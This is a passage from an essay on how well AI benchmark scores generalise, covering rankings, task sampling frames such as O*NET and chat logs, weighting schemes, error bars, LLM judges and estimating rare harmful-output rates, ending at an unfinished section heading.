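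A ranking also doesn't show how large a risk is. If one model gives dangerous instructions in 1 conversation out of 10,000 and another in 1 out of 1,000, the first is safer. It would still rank first if the rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. But with a million conversations a day, it would produce 100 dangerous answers a day at the lower rate and 10,000 at the higher one.

Rankings give only partial evidence that progress is real. Hardt argues that if we accept that AI has progressed, we must accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked. That is reasonable, but it takes the progress as given. A new model can beat an old one on a test because it is more able or because its developers prepared for the test, and the ranking is the same either way. The results on fresh ImageNet images and on *ImageNot* do rule out the worst possibility, that the gains of the 2010s existed only on one set of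 pictures. They do not answer the objection from Raji and colleagues that skill at sorting photographs is not general visual understanding.

*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that the choice of tasks can also favour some types of model and unfairly hold back others. When a benchmark averages many tasks, researchers may abandon a promising approach because of poor results on just one. *ImageNot* is evidence against this worry for image classification, because the same designs won on a very different dataset. But all nine designs it tested had succeeded on ImageNet, so the experiment could not reveal a design that researchers had abandoned because it did badly there.

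### When a choice between models is enough

Defenders of rankings can reply that many decisions, such as a developer's choice between two training methods, only require knowing which option is better. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, calls this using a benchmark as a compass rather than as a certificate that a system is ready for use. As Koyejo recounts, Hardy and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners and found that all of them used benchmarks to compare models. Academics thought public benchmarks suitable for tracking research, while people working on products and policy often found them inadequate for real decisions.

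Koyejo explains the difference partly by who is affected by a mistake. A developer who follows a misleading ranking wastes a training run and can try again. If a regulator approves an unsafe system, it harms people who had no say in the measurement. A company can also try a product on a small scale before committing to it, which is harder for a regulator that has to set a public standard in advance.

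This is a good defence of rankings in research, where developers make many small choices and can correct the bad ones. It works less well for buyers, even when they only have to choose between models. Suppose the firm has 10,000 claims a year and saves $5 on each one the model gets right. The better model leads by 10 points on the word problems, which would be worth $5,000 a year, but by only 8 points on real claims, worth $4,000. If the better model costs $4,500 a year more than its rival, the firm should buy the cheaper one, even though the word problems ranked the two models correctly.

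Buyers also tend to choose among the few best models, where rankings are least dependable. The top ImageNet models changed places on the new images because their original scores were nearly equal. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that two models can also look almost equal on a benchmark of mostly easy questions but differ clearly on the harder mix that a user cares about. Its analysis of 25 popular benchmarks found that such mismatches were common.

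A buyer can still use a rough ranking to draw up a shortlist. The firm could use public benchmarks to cut forty models to three, run those three on a few hundred real claims, and decide from the results whether any is worth buying.

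## Which population of tasks should a benchmark represent?

The firm with the expense claims could check its archive to see which kinds of claims it received and how often. Nobody has an archive like that for "economically valuable work" or "dangerous abilities", so someone has to choose which tasks count and how much weight to give each.

The four views disagree about how much the choice of population matters. It matters most to people who draw a test from real work, because their result is an average over a particular population. For those who start from a concept, the definition determines what belongs in the test, and a rare task can matter as much as a common one. The other two groups also use a particular mix of tasks, even if nobody planned it. Researchers who infer abilities from many benchmarks hope that any broad collection will give similar estimates, and those who rely on rankings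 hope that the models will stay in the same order if the mix changes.

Designers who do set out to represent a population have three main kinds of list to draw from.

| Sampling frame | What it offers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and their tasks, as in O*NET | Links to numbers of workers, wages and hours for most paid work | Unpaid and criminal activity, new kinds of work, and the details of how people do a task |
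| Logs of AI use | Real requests and how often people make them | People who don't use that system, and everything its users do without it |
| Experts' lists of what would matter if it occurred | Rare or future events with large consequences | How common each event is, and whatever the experts failed to think of |

### Where agent benchmarks fall on the job list

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents with the US labour market. They sampled 10,288 of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks and used the language model GPT-5 to match each one to entries in two outlines based on O*NET. One outline divides work into 23 job families, such as legal work, and the other into 41 activities, such as "getting information", which the team calls skills. A task could match several entries in each outline.

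The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a job family that accounts for 7.6 percent of US employment. Three other job families whose work is also done mostly on computers received very little attention.

| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

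Wang and colleagues suspect that designers choose work that is easy to describe and check. Their sample covers only benchmarks with tasks that take several steps, and they note that many neglected fields already have good tests of single steps. So the table shows a shortage of legal tests for agents, but not necessarily of legal tests in general.

People checked GPT-5's matches, but the paper gives two differing descriptions of the check. The main text reports 90 randomly chosen examples and two annotators, with agreement of 90.9 percent on job families and 89.3 percent on skills. An appendix reports 20 examples from each benchmark and three annotators, with agreement of 92 and 93 percent. According to the appendix, the annotators graded GPT-5's answers instead of labelling the tasks on their own, which tends to raise agreement.

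Agreement of about 90 percent is enough to support the broad pattern, but not the exact size of the small shares. The 0.3 percent for legal work is about 58 of the 19,179 examples the team counted. If GPT-5 had mislabeled just 1 in 330 non-legal examples as legal, those errors would account for all 58.

Wang and colleagues found that benchmarks concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which they estimate make up only 3.1 and 2.4 percent of employment. These figures weight each occupation's workers by how important the skill is to the job, and are not shares of workers. If 41 skills shared the total equally, each would get 2.4 percent, so these two are about as important as an average skill. Benchmarks still overemphasise them, but the small percentages make the mismatch look worse than it is.

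### What the coverage figures count

Wang and colleagues report that the benchmarks together cover 56.5 percent of job domains and 85.4 percent of skills. They define coverage as the share of paths through an outline that the examples reach. Their domain outline runs from the 23 families to 743 occupations and 5,806 tasks that involve computers, so a reader could easily take 56.5 percent to mean that the benchmarks cover more than half of those tasks.

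The percentages fit a much coarser count, of 23 families and 41 skills. Thirteen of 23 families is 56.5 percent, and 35 of 41 skills is 85.4 percent. Every domain figure the paper gives for a single benchmark also matches a whole number of families out of 23. SWE-bench's 13.0 percent is three families, and GDPval's 47.8 percent is eleven. All but three of the skill figures match a whole number of skills out of 41. The other three fit ninths, probably because the team counted nine broader groups of skills in those cases. TravelPlanner therefore appears to cover slightly more skills than WebArena (44.4 percent against 43.9), but it probably reaches 4 of 9 broad groups, while WebArena reaches 18 of 41 specific skills.

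When coverage is measured by counting families, one example is enough to cover a whole family. A single request to draft a lease would cover all legal work, including the work of judges and court clerks. The count also doesn't reflect proportions, so legal work would count as covered whether it supplied 58 examples or 5,800.

Even at this level, the number of activities a benchmark covers depends on who matches its tasks to them. OpenAI matched GDPval's 220 published tasks to 26 of the 41 activities, while Wang and colleagues matched the same number of tasks to 24.

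### One set of benchmarks, four answers

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026, uses a similar method but counts in smaller units. Mercor selected 29 benchmarks that leading models had not yet mastered and used a language model to tag each prompt with every matching task in O*NET. A task is covered if it has at least five prompts, and an occupation is covered if at least one of its tasks is covered.

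| Unit | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Job families with a covered occupation | 16 of 22 | 73% |
| Occupations with a covered task | 208 of 923 | 23% |
| Tasks | 924 of 18,797 | 5% |
| Working hours | No count | About 10% |

All four rows describe the same prompts. The 208 covered occupations average 4.4 covered tasks each, while an average occupation has about 20 tasks, so most of the tasks in a typical "covered" occupation are not covered.

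Coverage also depends on how many prompts a task needs to count as covered. If a benchmark spread 80 prompts evenly over 20 tasks, all 20 would be covered at a threshold of one prompt, and none at a threshold of five. Requiring five prompts sensibly keeps a few stray tags from counting as coverage, but five are too few to estimate accurately how well a model does a task. If a model got about half of them right, the margin of error on its score would be more than 40 percentage points.

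Counting individual tasks can still be too coarse. One of the 22 tasks listed for lawyers combines writing and checking many kinds of legal documents, including leases, wills and patent applications. Five prompts about leases would count as covering this task, but they wouldn't test whether a model can handle patent applications.

Legal work looks neglected in the figures from Wang and colleagues, but 5 of 7 legal occupations count as covered on Mercor's map. Both can be right, since a small share of all examples may be enough to give five occupations the five prompts each needs to count. Mercor adds that lawyers' tasks are heavily covered, while legal secretaries' and court clerks' tasks have almost no coverage.

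The two studies also seem to disagree about whether economic value guides the choice of tasks. Wang and colleagues think convenience explains the choice better. Mercor finds that benchmarks are more likely to cover tasks from occupations with larger total wages, and concludes that the field is starting with the biggest labour markets. But Mercor limited how many benchmarks it took from each job family because there are so many software tests, so its map cannot show how heavily benchmarks concentrate on software. Both studies could be right if designers put most of their effort into software and direct the rest towards occupations with large total wages.

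Mercor has a commercial interest in the result. Its *Off-the-shelf data* advertises ready-made sets of tasks that AI developers can license, and a map full of gaps suggests that they should buy more. Mercor also included its own APEX benchmarks among the 29. It does call the results provisional and acknowledges that an incomplete list of benchmarks makes coverage look lower than it is. Repeating the count with benchmarks that Mercor left out would test how much this matters.

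### Tasks missing from the job list

These percentages also depend on the official list of tasks being complete. In *TaskNet*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026) built an alternative list by interviewing workers. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* that 132 workers in six occupations gave 2,726 descriptions of things they do. The researchers condensed these into 202 tasks, and 318 other workers rated how relevant and important each one was. Seventy-nine of the 202 tasks had no counterpart in O*NET, and another 58 refined an existing entry.

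The new list also has gaps. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026) reports that the official list has 118 tasks for these occupations and that TaskNet matched only 75 percent of them. About 30 official tasks therefore never came up clearly enough in the interviews to make the new list.

| Source of tasks to check against | TaskNet covered | Official list covered |
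|---|---|---|
| Workers whose interviews did not help build TaskNet | 89% | 79% |
| Employers' job adverts | 72.5% | 70.2% |

TaskNet's lead shrinks from 10 points to about 2 when the comparison uses job adverts. Interviews may capture everyday chores that employers never advertise. They may also favour a list that came from similar interviews. Either way, the official list covered 79 percent of what the extra workers described, so the 79 missing tasks are probably less common than the ones it contains.

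Older job lists lack some tasks because those tasks are new. EconoTimes reports that Mercor attributes five of TaskNet's tasks to the spread of AI, including designing prompts and reviewing legal material that a model wrote.

Weights can be missing even when the tasks are present. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of how people configure AI agents, weights each task in O*NET by its rated importance. Of the 18,797 tasks, 17,951 have a valid rating, and 26 occupations have no tasks with a valid rating. A benchmark designer who used these weights would implicitly give those occupations a weight of zero.

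### What a chat log counts

A log of AI use avoids some of these problems because it records what people actually asked. But a task can be common in a log for several reasons. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, express a task's share of chats, $c_t$, as

$$c_t = \frac{\omega_t \, a_t \, n_t}{\sum_s \omega_s \, a_s \, n_s}$$

Here $\omega_t$ is the task's share of all work, $a_t$ is the share of workers doing the task who use AI for it, and $n_t$ is the number of chats each use takes. The denominator sums the same product over all tasks.

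Suppose that scheduling is 20 percent of work and report writing is 10 percent. Thirty percent of workers use AI for scheduling, with one chat each time, and 60 percent use it for reports, with four chats each time. Multiplying the share of work, the rate of AI use and the number of chats gives 0.06 for scheduling and 0.24 for reports. A log of these chats would contain four times as many about reports, although people do twice as much scheduling. Its proportions can be used to predict what the next chat will be about, but they don't represent how work is divided between the two tasks.

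Bick and colleagues compared logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot with a US survey that they ran four times between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw the ten most important tasks for their occupation and reported which ones they did and which they used AI for. Among the three sets of logs and the survey, no two had a correlation above 0.4. The ten most common tasks made up between 46 and 61 percent of AI use in the logs, compared with 22 percent in the survey.

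Much of the disagreement seems to come from how software labels the chats. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT messages are labeled "Edit written materials or documents", yet only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. When a lawyer asks for help with the wording of a contract, the matching O*NET task is drafting a legal document, but a classifier that doesn't know the user is a lawyer labels the request as editing.

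The survey is also imperfect, because it could not record editing by workers whose ten tasks did not include it. The gap arises because the logs record activities, while the job list records activities done for a particular purpose. It does not mean that people edit less than the logs suggest. Bick and colleagues suggest sorting chats into basic activities instead, and at that level writing is the most common use in both their surveys and the ChatGPT data. The purpose still matters to a benchmark designer, because the 15 percent of a test devoted to editing could consist of blog posts or contracts, and a model might do much better on one than on the other.

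### Abilities that nobody has used yet

Logs have a deeper problem when a benchmark is meant to measure what a model could do, because people seldom keep asking for something that fails. If a system can't repair a large software project, its log will contain few serious requests for such repairs, and scores on a test that copies the log will barely rise when a later model can do them. Trace2Eval, which samples requests to coding agents, has this limit however closely its sample matches the log.

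People also leave AI abilities unused for reasons unrelated to the model. Bick and colleagues found that office and administrative workers use AI less than predictions of its usefulness would suggest, and mention compliance rules, data privacy and modest technical skills as possible reasons. Use also changes as people learn. Among workers who used AI for at least one task, those who had started at least six months earlier used it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users with similar jobs. Keen users starting early may explain some of that difference, but two further tests in the paper also suggest that experience with one task leads people to try AI on others. A log from last year therefore underrepresents uses that people are only beginning to discover.

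The problem is most serious for dangerous abilities. If the log contains no requests for help making a weapon, weighting tasks by their frequency in the log gives that category zero weight, and the overall score is the same whether the model is useless or expert at it.

For such cases, experts have to list what would matter if it occurred. AI research is one example, because a model that could do the work of AI researchers might speed up AI progress. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* proposes a comprehensive set of AI research benchmarks as an early indicator of this. Designers first need to know what the research consists of, and the job list is little help. Its nearest occupation, "Computer and Information Research Scientists", has 15 tasks, and one of them, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe almost anything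 an AI researcher does.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a specialized list of more than sixty tasks, in six categories that follow the research cycle. The "Run" category, for instance, includes watching a training run for faults and keeping large computer clusters working. Epoch AI rates how far current systems automate each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it with little or no human involvement). The team split a task when two parts of it seemed likely to be automated at very different times.

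This breakdown is far more useful to a benchmark designer than a single vague entry. But it is a first attempt, based on reading and brainstorming, and Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective. The team also notes that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, in which case a list of what human researchers do would miss the important part. Some tasks might disappear. For example, people write memos to tell colleagues what they found, but AI systems may share results in other ways.

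### How the weights change the answer

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, made up of clerks who earn $40,000, programmers who earn $120,000 and lawyers who earn $160,000. Model A gets 40 percent of clerical tasks right, 90 percent of programming tasks and 20 percent of legal tasks. Model B gets 60 percent of each kind right.

| Weights | Clerical | Programming | Legal | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
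| Employment | 75% | 20% | 5% | 49% | 60% |
| Total wages | 48% | 39% | 13% | 57% | 60% |
| Current AI use | 20% | 70% | 10% | 73% | 60% |
| Potential harm from mistakes | 10% | 10% | 80% | 29% | 60% |

Model A's score ranges from 29 to 73 percent, and it beats model B only when the weights follow current use.

Each set of weights suits a different purpose. Employment weights count every worker equally, so they suit a government that wants to know how many people's jobs might change. Wage weights count a lawyer who earns as much as four clerks the same as those four clerks combined. They suit an investor estimating the value of the work, but they undercount useful work that pays badly or not at all. Usage weights suit a company that wants to serve its present customers. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked workers which tasks they wanted AI agents to automate or help with, and a designer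 could also give more weight to those tasks.

Potential harm is the hardest to measure, because the worst cases may never have happened. Records of past harm can help with familiar dangers. *Extensions of occupational relatedness*, from the JAAT project, which matches text to lists of job tasks, used 111,109 US reports of workplace accidents to identify 610 tasks linked to at least one incident. These reports cover injuries to workers, though, and most of the harm someone could do with a language model would not appear in them.

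A weighted average can also be the wrong calculation. It lets success on one task make up for failure on another, which is reasonable for a firm that can give each task to whoever does it best. But a safety evaluator wants to know whether a model can do any of several dangerous things, and a model with a low average might still be able to do one of them. In research, the slowest step can determine how long a project takes. If a project has 60 equally long steps done in sequence, and AI makes 54 of them instant, the project is only ten times faster, and any further speedup has to come from the remaining six steps.

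### What would settle a dispute over weights

Some of these disputes are about facts. Nobody knows exactly how Americans divide their working hours among tasks, so Mercor relied on estimates from a language model. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) instead used survey answers about how often workers do each task. Reading its results as shares of time means assuming that every task in an occupation takes equally long to do once. A five-minute task done every workday would then count five times as much as a four-hour task done once a week, although the four-hour task takes up almost ten times as much of the week. Time diaries from a sample of workers could show which estimates are more accurate.

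Disagreement about the weights does not always affect which model wins. If one model beats another in every category, it wins under any weights. Otherwise, anyone can calculate how far the weights would have to move to change the result. In the example, with legal work fixed at 5 percent, model A overtakes model B only if programming makes up more than 42 percent of the total. Model B therefore wins whether programming is 10 or 30 percent of the work. These checks require developers to publish scores by category, and each category needs enough items to make its score reliable.

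Two people who disagree about how to weight a benchmark's tasks can test their weights if both want to forecast the same thing, such as how much money a firm will save with a model. They could write down their weights in advance, then compare each forecast with what the firm saves. But if one cares about savings and the other about how many people lose their jobs, no forecast will settle which weights are right. They should report separate scores because they want to know different things.

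## How far does a score generalise beyond the questions asked?

Even if everyone agreed on which tasks a benchmark should represent, its items would be only a small sample of them. The right margin of error for a score depends on whether someone wants to know the model's benchmark accuracy or its generalized accuracy, which Keller and colleagues distinguish (82 and 80 percent in the expense example). An estimate of benchmark accuracy is affected only by differences between runs, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls prediction noise. An estimate of generalized accuracy is also affected by data noise, which comes from the items the designer happened to draw.

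### Two margins of error for one score

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) splits the variance of a score into a part for each kind of noise and uses these parts to derive a formula for each kind of accuracy.

Suppose a benchmark has $n$ items and the model answers each one $k$ times. Let $x_i$ be its chance of getting item $i$ right. $W$ is the average of $x_i(1 - x_i)$, which measures how inconsistent the model is on a single item. $V$ is the variance of $x_i$, which measures how much the items differ from one another. The standard error, or typical size of the error due to chance, is then

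$$SE_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{W}{nk}}, \qquad SE_{\text{generalized}} = \sqrt{\frac{V + W/k}{n}}$$

Suppose a model answers the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. It always solves 60 percent of them, never solves 20 percent, and solves each of the other 20 percent half the time, so its accuracy is 70 percent. Only the last group adds to $W$, which is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. $V$ is the average of $x_i^2$ minus the square of the average $x_i$, or 0.65 − 0.49 = 0.16.

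| Runs per item | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 points | 3.3 points |
| 10 | 0.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.8 points |

The usual method estimates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the results by $\sqrt{n}$, which gives 3.3 points with one run per item. NIST explains that the resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. The standard deviation includes differences between items, which add uncertainty only when the score is meant to cover other items the designer could have drawn. For accuracy on exactly these 198 items, the usual interval is about twice as wide as it should be.

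Another mistake is to treat ten runs of 198 items as 1,980 separate results. The usual method then gives a standard error of 1.0 point, which is twice the correct figure for benchmark accuracy and about a third of that for generalized accuracy. It would be correct for generalized accuracy if the evaluator had used 1,980 different items. New items are therefore far more useful than repeat runs for estimating generalized accuracy, though someone has to write and check them.

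Evaluators can also make a model more consistent by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. At the lowest setting, our model would either always or never solve each item it now solves half the time. That would move all the variance from $W$ to $V$, so the standard error for generalized accuracy would stay at 3.3 points however many times the evaluator ran the test.

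### What a statistical model of the results adds

NIST compared these averages with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which is well established in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation. In a typical version, a model's chance of answering a question correctly follows the curve from item response theory, with every slope set to 1. The GLMM also treats question difficulties as draws from a normal distribution, so it can predict results on questions that nobody has written yet.

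NIST tested 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual set of exam questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM's estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the plain averages but had narrower intervals. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, such as that each question has a single difficulty for all 22 models. That assumption would fail if some models had trained on leaked answers to certain questions. Evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data.

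The fitted difficulties show that chemistry questions were especially hard for these models. They were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels, so either different questions are hard for people and models, or the labels are wrong even for people.

The method can also show that identical scores have different causes. The models averaged about 83 percent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on reading small tables and the other on spotting invalid arguments. On the table task, models were more consistent on each question, but the questions differed more from one another. In the extreme case, a model would always solve 83 percent of the table questions and never solve the rest, but would solve every logic question 83 percent of the time. Running each question ten times instead of once would then leave the standard error for generalized accuracy unchanged on the table task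 and cut it by two-thirds on the logic task.

### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models answer the same questions, an evaluator can compare them question by question instead of comparing their averages. Questions that are easy or hard for both models then cancel out. Suppose that, of 198 questions, both models solve 121, neither solves 53, model A alone solves 18, and model B alone solves 6. A leads by 6.1 percentage points. If the evaluator treats the two scores as unrelated, the margin of error is 9.2 points, so the lead could easily be luck. The paired calculation uses the same answers and gives a margin of 4.8 points, so the lead is probably not luck.

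The gain from pairing depends on how far the same questions are hard for both models. Miller gives an example where each model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across questions, and the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5. He reports that pairing cuts the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but his formula gives 1/12, which is a cut of half.

This slip affects Miller's advice on benchmark size. He calculates that detecting a true difference of 3 points 80 percent of the time takes 969 questions if the noise from repeat runs is negligible. The corrected figure is 727. For a 198-question benchmark with noisy runs, running each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest difference it can reliably detect from 12.9 points to 6.8 after correction (Miller has 13.2 and 7.5). With either set of figures, a benchmark of this size cannot reliably separate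 two models that differ by 3 points.

### Questions that come in groups

The formulas above assume that each item is a separate draw. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, or put one question into several languages. A model that misreads the passage may get all its questions wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller calculated standard errors for real results with and without an adjustment for this grouping. The adjustment tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but raised it by 10 percent on another reading test, RACE-H.

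If $m$ questions share each source and the correlation between two questions from the same source is $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this rule on GSM-Symbolic, which turns GSM8K questions into templates and fills them with new names and numbers. The correlation between variants of a template was about 0.74. By the rule, a test with ten variants of each of ten templates should have 2.8 times the standard error of a test with 100 independent problems, which makes it worth about 13 independent problems. Over repeated draws, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 with ten, about 3.4 times as large. The rule underestimated the increase because 100 templates were much of the available pool, so scores in that group varied less between draws.

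Tasks from the same software project have much less in common. On SWE-bench, Qiu found a typical correlation of about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks drawn from two projects were only as informative as about 26 drawn at random from the whole benchmark.

A benchmark with very few sources can't show how much sources differ. Qiu tried to estimate this by resampling whole projects from the 40 tasks. With two projects, the 95 percent intervals contained the true score only 53 percent of the time, and with one project they never did. When Qiu instead estimated the correlation from ten other systems' public results, the intervals contained the true score about 95 percent of the time.

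The same concern applies to whole testing programmes. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST warned against reading too much into early results from its new programme, because the programme starts with few datasets and tasks.

### Small benchmarks and perfect scores

The usual margin of error also assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is approximately true only with enough items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation fails on the small, specialised benchmarks that are becoming common, such as MLE-bench, which has 75 machine learning competitions. In their simulations with 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95 percent of the time did so 92.5 percent of the time.

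That shortfall is smaller than the one caused by ignoring shared templates. The usual formula fails more seriously when accuracy is close to 0 or 100 percent. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives 100 percent with a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, an older alternative that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 84 to 100 percent. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely has nearly the same lower limit. Both take a line or two of code, so there is little reason to use the usual formula on a small test.

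### Controlling the mix of items

Stratified sampling removes one source of luck by fixing how many items come from each category. With $p_v$ for a category's share of the target, $\sigma_v^2$ for the variance of scores within it and $n_v$ for the number of items drawn from it, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\sum_v \frac{p_v^2\, \sigma_v^2}{n_v}}$$

Suppose 90 percent of a firm's invoices are routine and a model gets 99 percent of those right, while the other 10 percent are disputed and it gets half of them right. Its true accuracy is 94 percent. An estimate from a simple random sample of 200 invoices has a standard error of 1.7 points. Drawing 180 routine and 20 disputed invoices reduces the error to 1.3 points. Drawing 128 routine and 72 disputed invoices reduces it to 1.0, because results vary most among the disputed ones. With that last sample, the firm has to weight each group by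 its true share, since a plain average would give about 81 percent.

In Qiu's experiment on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the usual 95 percent intervals contained the true score only 58 percent of the time when the mix of problems varied between draws. Each draw took all the problems from 12 of 35 groups, defined by subject and difficulty. With a fixed mix, the intervals contained the true score 99 percent of the time.

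Evaluators can also correct for an unrepresentative mix of tasks after the test. In Qiu's data, choosing software projects with equal probability, whatever their size, lowered SWE-bench scores by 3 to 4 points. Reweighting by task difficulty removed most of that error and made the scores less variable.

### Correcting cheap grades with a few human ones

Essays, reports and web pages have no answer key, and expert grading is slow. Many evaluators therefore use a language model as a judge. Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's errors by having people regrade a small random sample. If the judge alone grades $N$ answers, and both the judge and people grade another $h$, the estimate is

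$$\hat{G} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=1}^{h} (s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

where $\tilde{s}$ is the judge's grade and $s$ is the human one. The first term is the judge's average, and the second is the correction.

Suppose a judge passes 80 percent of 10,000 answers. On another 200, it passes 78 percent and people pass 70 percent. The judge's pass rate is 8 points too high on those 200, so the corrected score for the 10,000 is 72 percent. The correction is uncertain because it comes from only 200 answers. If the judge passed 26 answers that people failed and failed 10 that people passed, the corrected score has a standard error of 3.0 points, hardly better than the 3.2 from using the 200 human grades alone. A standard refinement automatically gives the judge's grades less weight, which reduces the standard error to 2.7.

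Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how much a judge's grades can add to human ones. If the evaluator draws answers uniformly at random, no unbiased method that treats the grades as simple passes and fails can multiply the effective number of human grades by more than $1/(1 - r^2)$, where $r$ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones. In the example, $r^2$ is 0.30, so 200 human grades are worth at most 286, even with unlimited grades from the judge.

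Their main result concerns new models that may be better than the judge. If the judge agrees with the true grades no more often than the model gets its tasks right, $r^2$ cannot exceed one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of human grades needed. For example, a model might get 10 answers in 100 wrong while the judge misgrades 10. People then have to estimate a judging error rate as large as the failure rate they wanted to measure.

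In tests on two benchmarks, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when strong models judged much weaker ones, and it was often well below two. The models tested are now old, but the proof applies to any model, provided that judging is about as hard as doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades could reduce the number of human grades needed by up to three-quarters. Such a judge might be realistic where checking is easy, such as confirming that a program runs.

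### Why an accurate judge can still mislead

Without a correction, even a fairly accurate judge can put models in the wrong order, as in a case given by Dorner and colleagues. In a small illustration of their case, a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the evaluator uses its answers as the key. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 10 more. Each extra correct answer contradicts the key and loses a point, so A scores 95 and B scores 90, even though B answered more questions correctly.

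A correction for a judge's errors that was estimated on one model may not suit another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this makes comparisons between models more fragile than single scores. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and allows them to differ between groups of answers.

Correcting for a known bias can also make a judge less accurate. LLM judges often prefer long answers, and evaluators may adjust the scores for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, people also gave longer summaries higher scores, and adjusting for length made it harder to identify the best ones. With a random sample of human grades, evaluators don't have to guess which of the judge's preferences are mistakes.

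### Failures too rare to appear in testing

A model that produces no dangerous answers in 1,000 trials could still have a failure rate of 3 in 1,000. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1 - 0.003)^{1000}$, or about 5 percent, so the test rules out higher rates with 95 percent confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, an evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure.

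Even the bound of 3 in 1,000 assumes independent trials and perfect grading. If the 1,000 trials were ten runs of 100 prompts, and each prompt either always or never caused a failure, the bound would be 3 in 100. If the judge detected only half of all failures, the bound would double.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries is more worrying than one that does so once in a billion, but both would usually look safe in a single trial.

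They then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts. Suppose that, of 1,000 test prompts, the top 1 percent have elicitation probabilities of at least $10^{-6}$, and the top 0.1 percent at least $10^{-4}$. As the prompts became ten times rarer, the exponent shrank by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third each time the prompts become ten times rarer, to 2.7 and then 1.8. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts should therefore have a probability of about $10^{-1.8}$, or 1.7 percent. In practice, the researchers take logarithms twice and fit a straight line to the ten highest values.

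They tested this on automatically written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, 72 percent were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must be off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Many of those misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average error in the probabilities themselves was below 0.02. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time.

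Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller test that sampled full answers and searched them for key terms, the method was right 75 percent of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half. The method is useful as an early warning, but it is not accurate enough for a low forecast to count as proof of safety.

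The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, while deployed models can receive billions of queries. They also assume that test prompts and real ones come from the same distribution, which may not hold when attackers adapt to the model. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* adds that the pattern may reflect how harmfulness varies among the prompts in a dataset more than how a model's answers vary in a given situation.

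Another approach is importance sampling, in which the evaluator tests more of the inputs that are likely to cause failure, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. If a type of input is 100 times as common in the test as in real use, each failure on it counts for a hundredth. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) found that this beat both ordinary sampling and an extrapolation from the model's internal calculations, though only on small models. To set the weights, the evaluator still has to know how common each input is in real use.

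### When nobody drew the items at random

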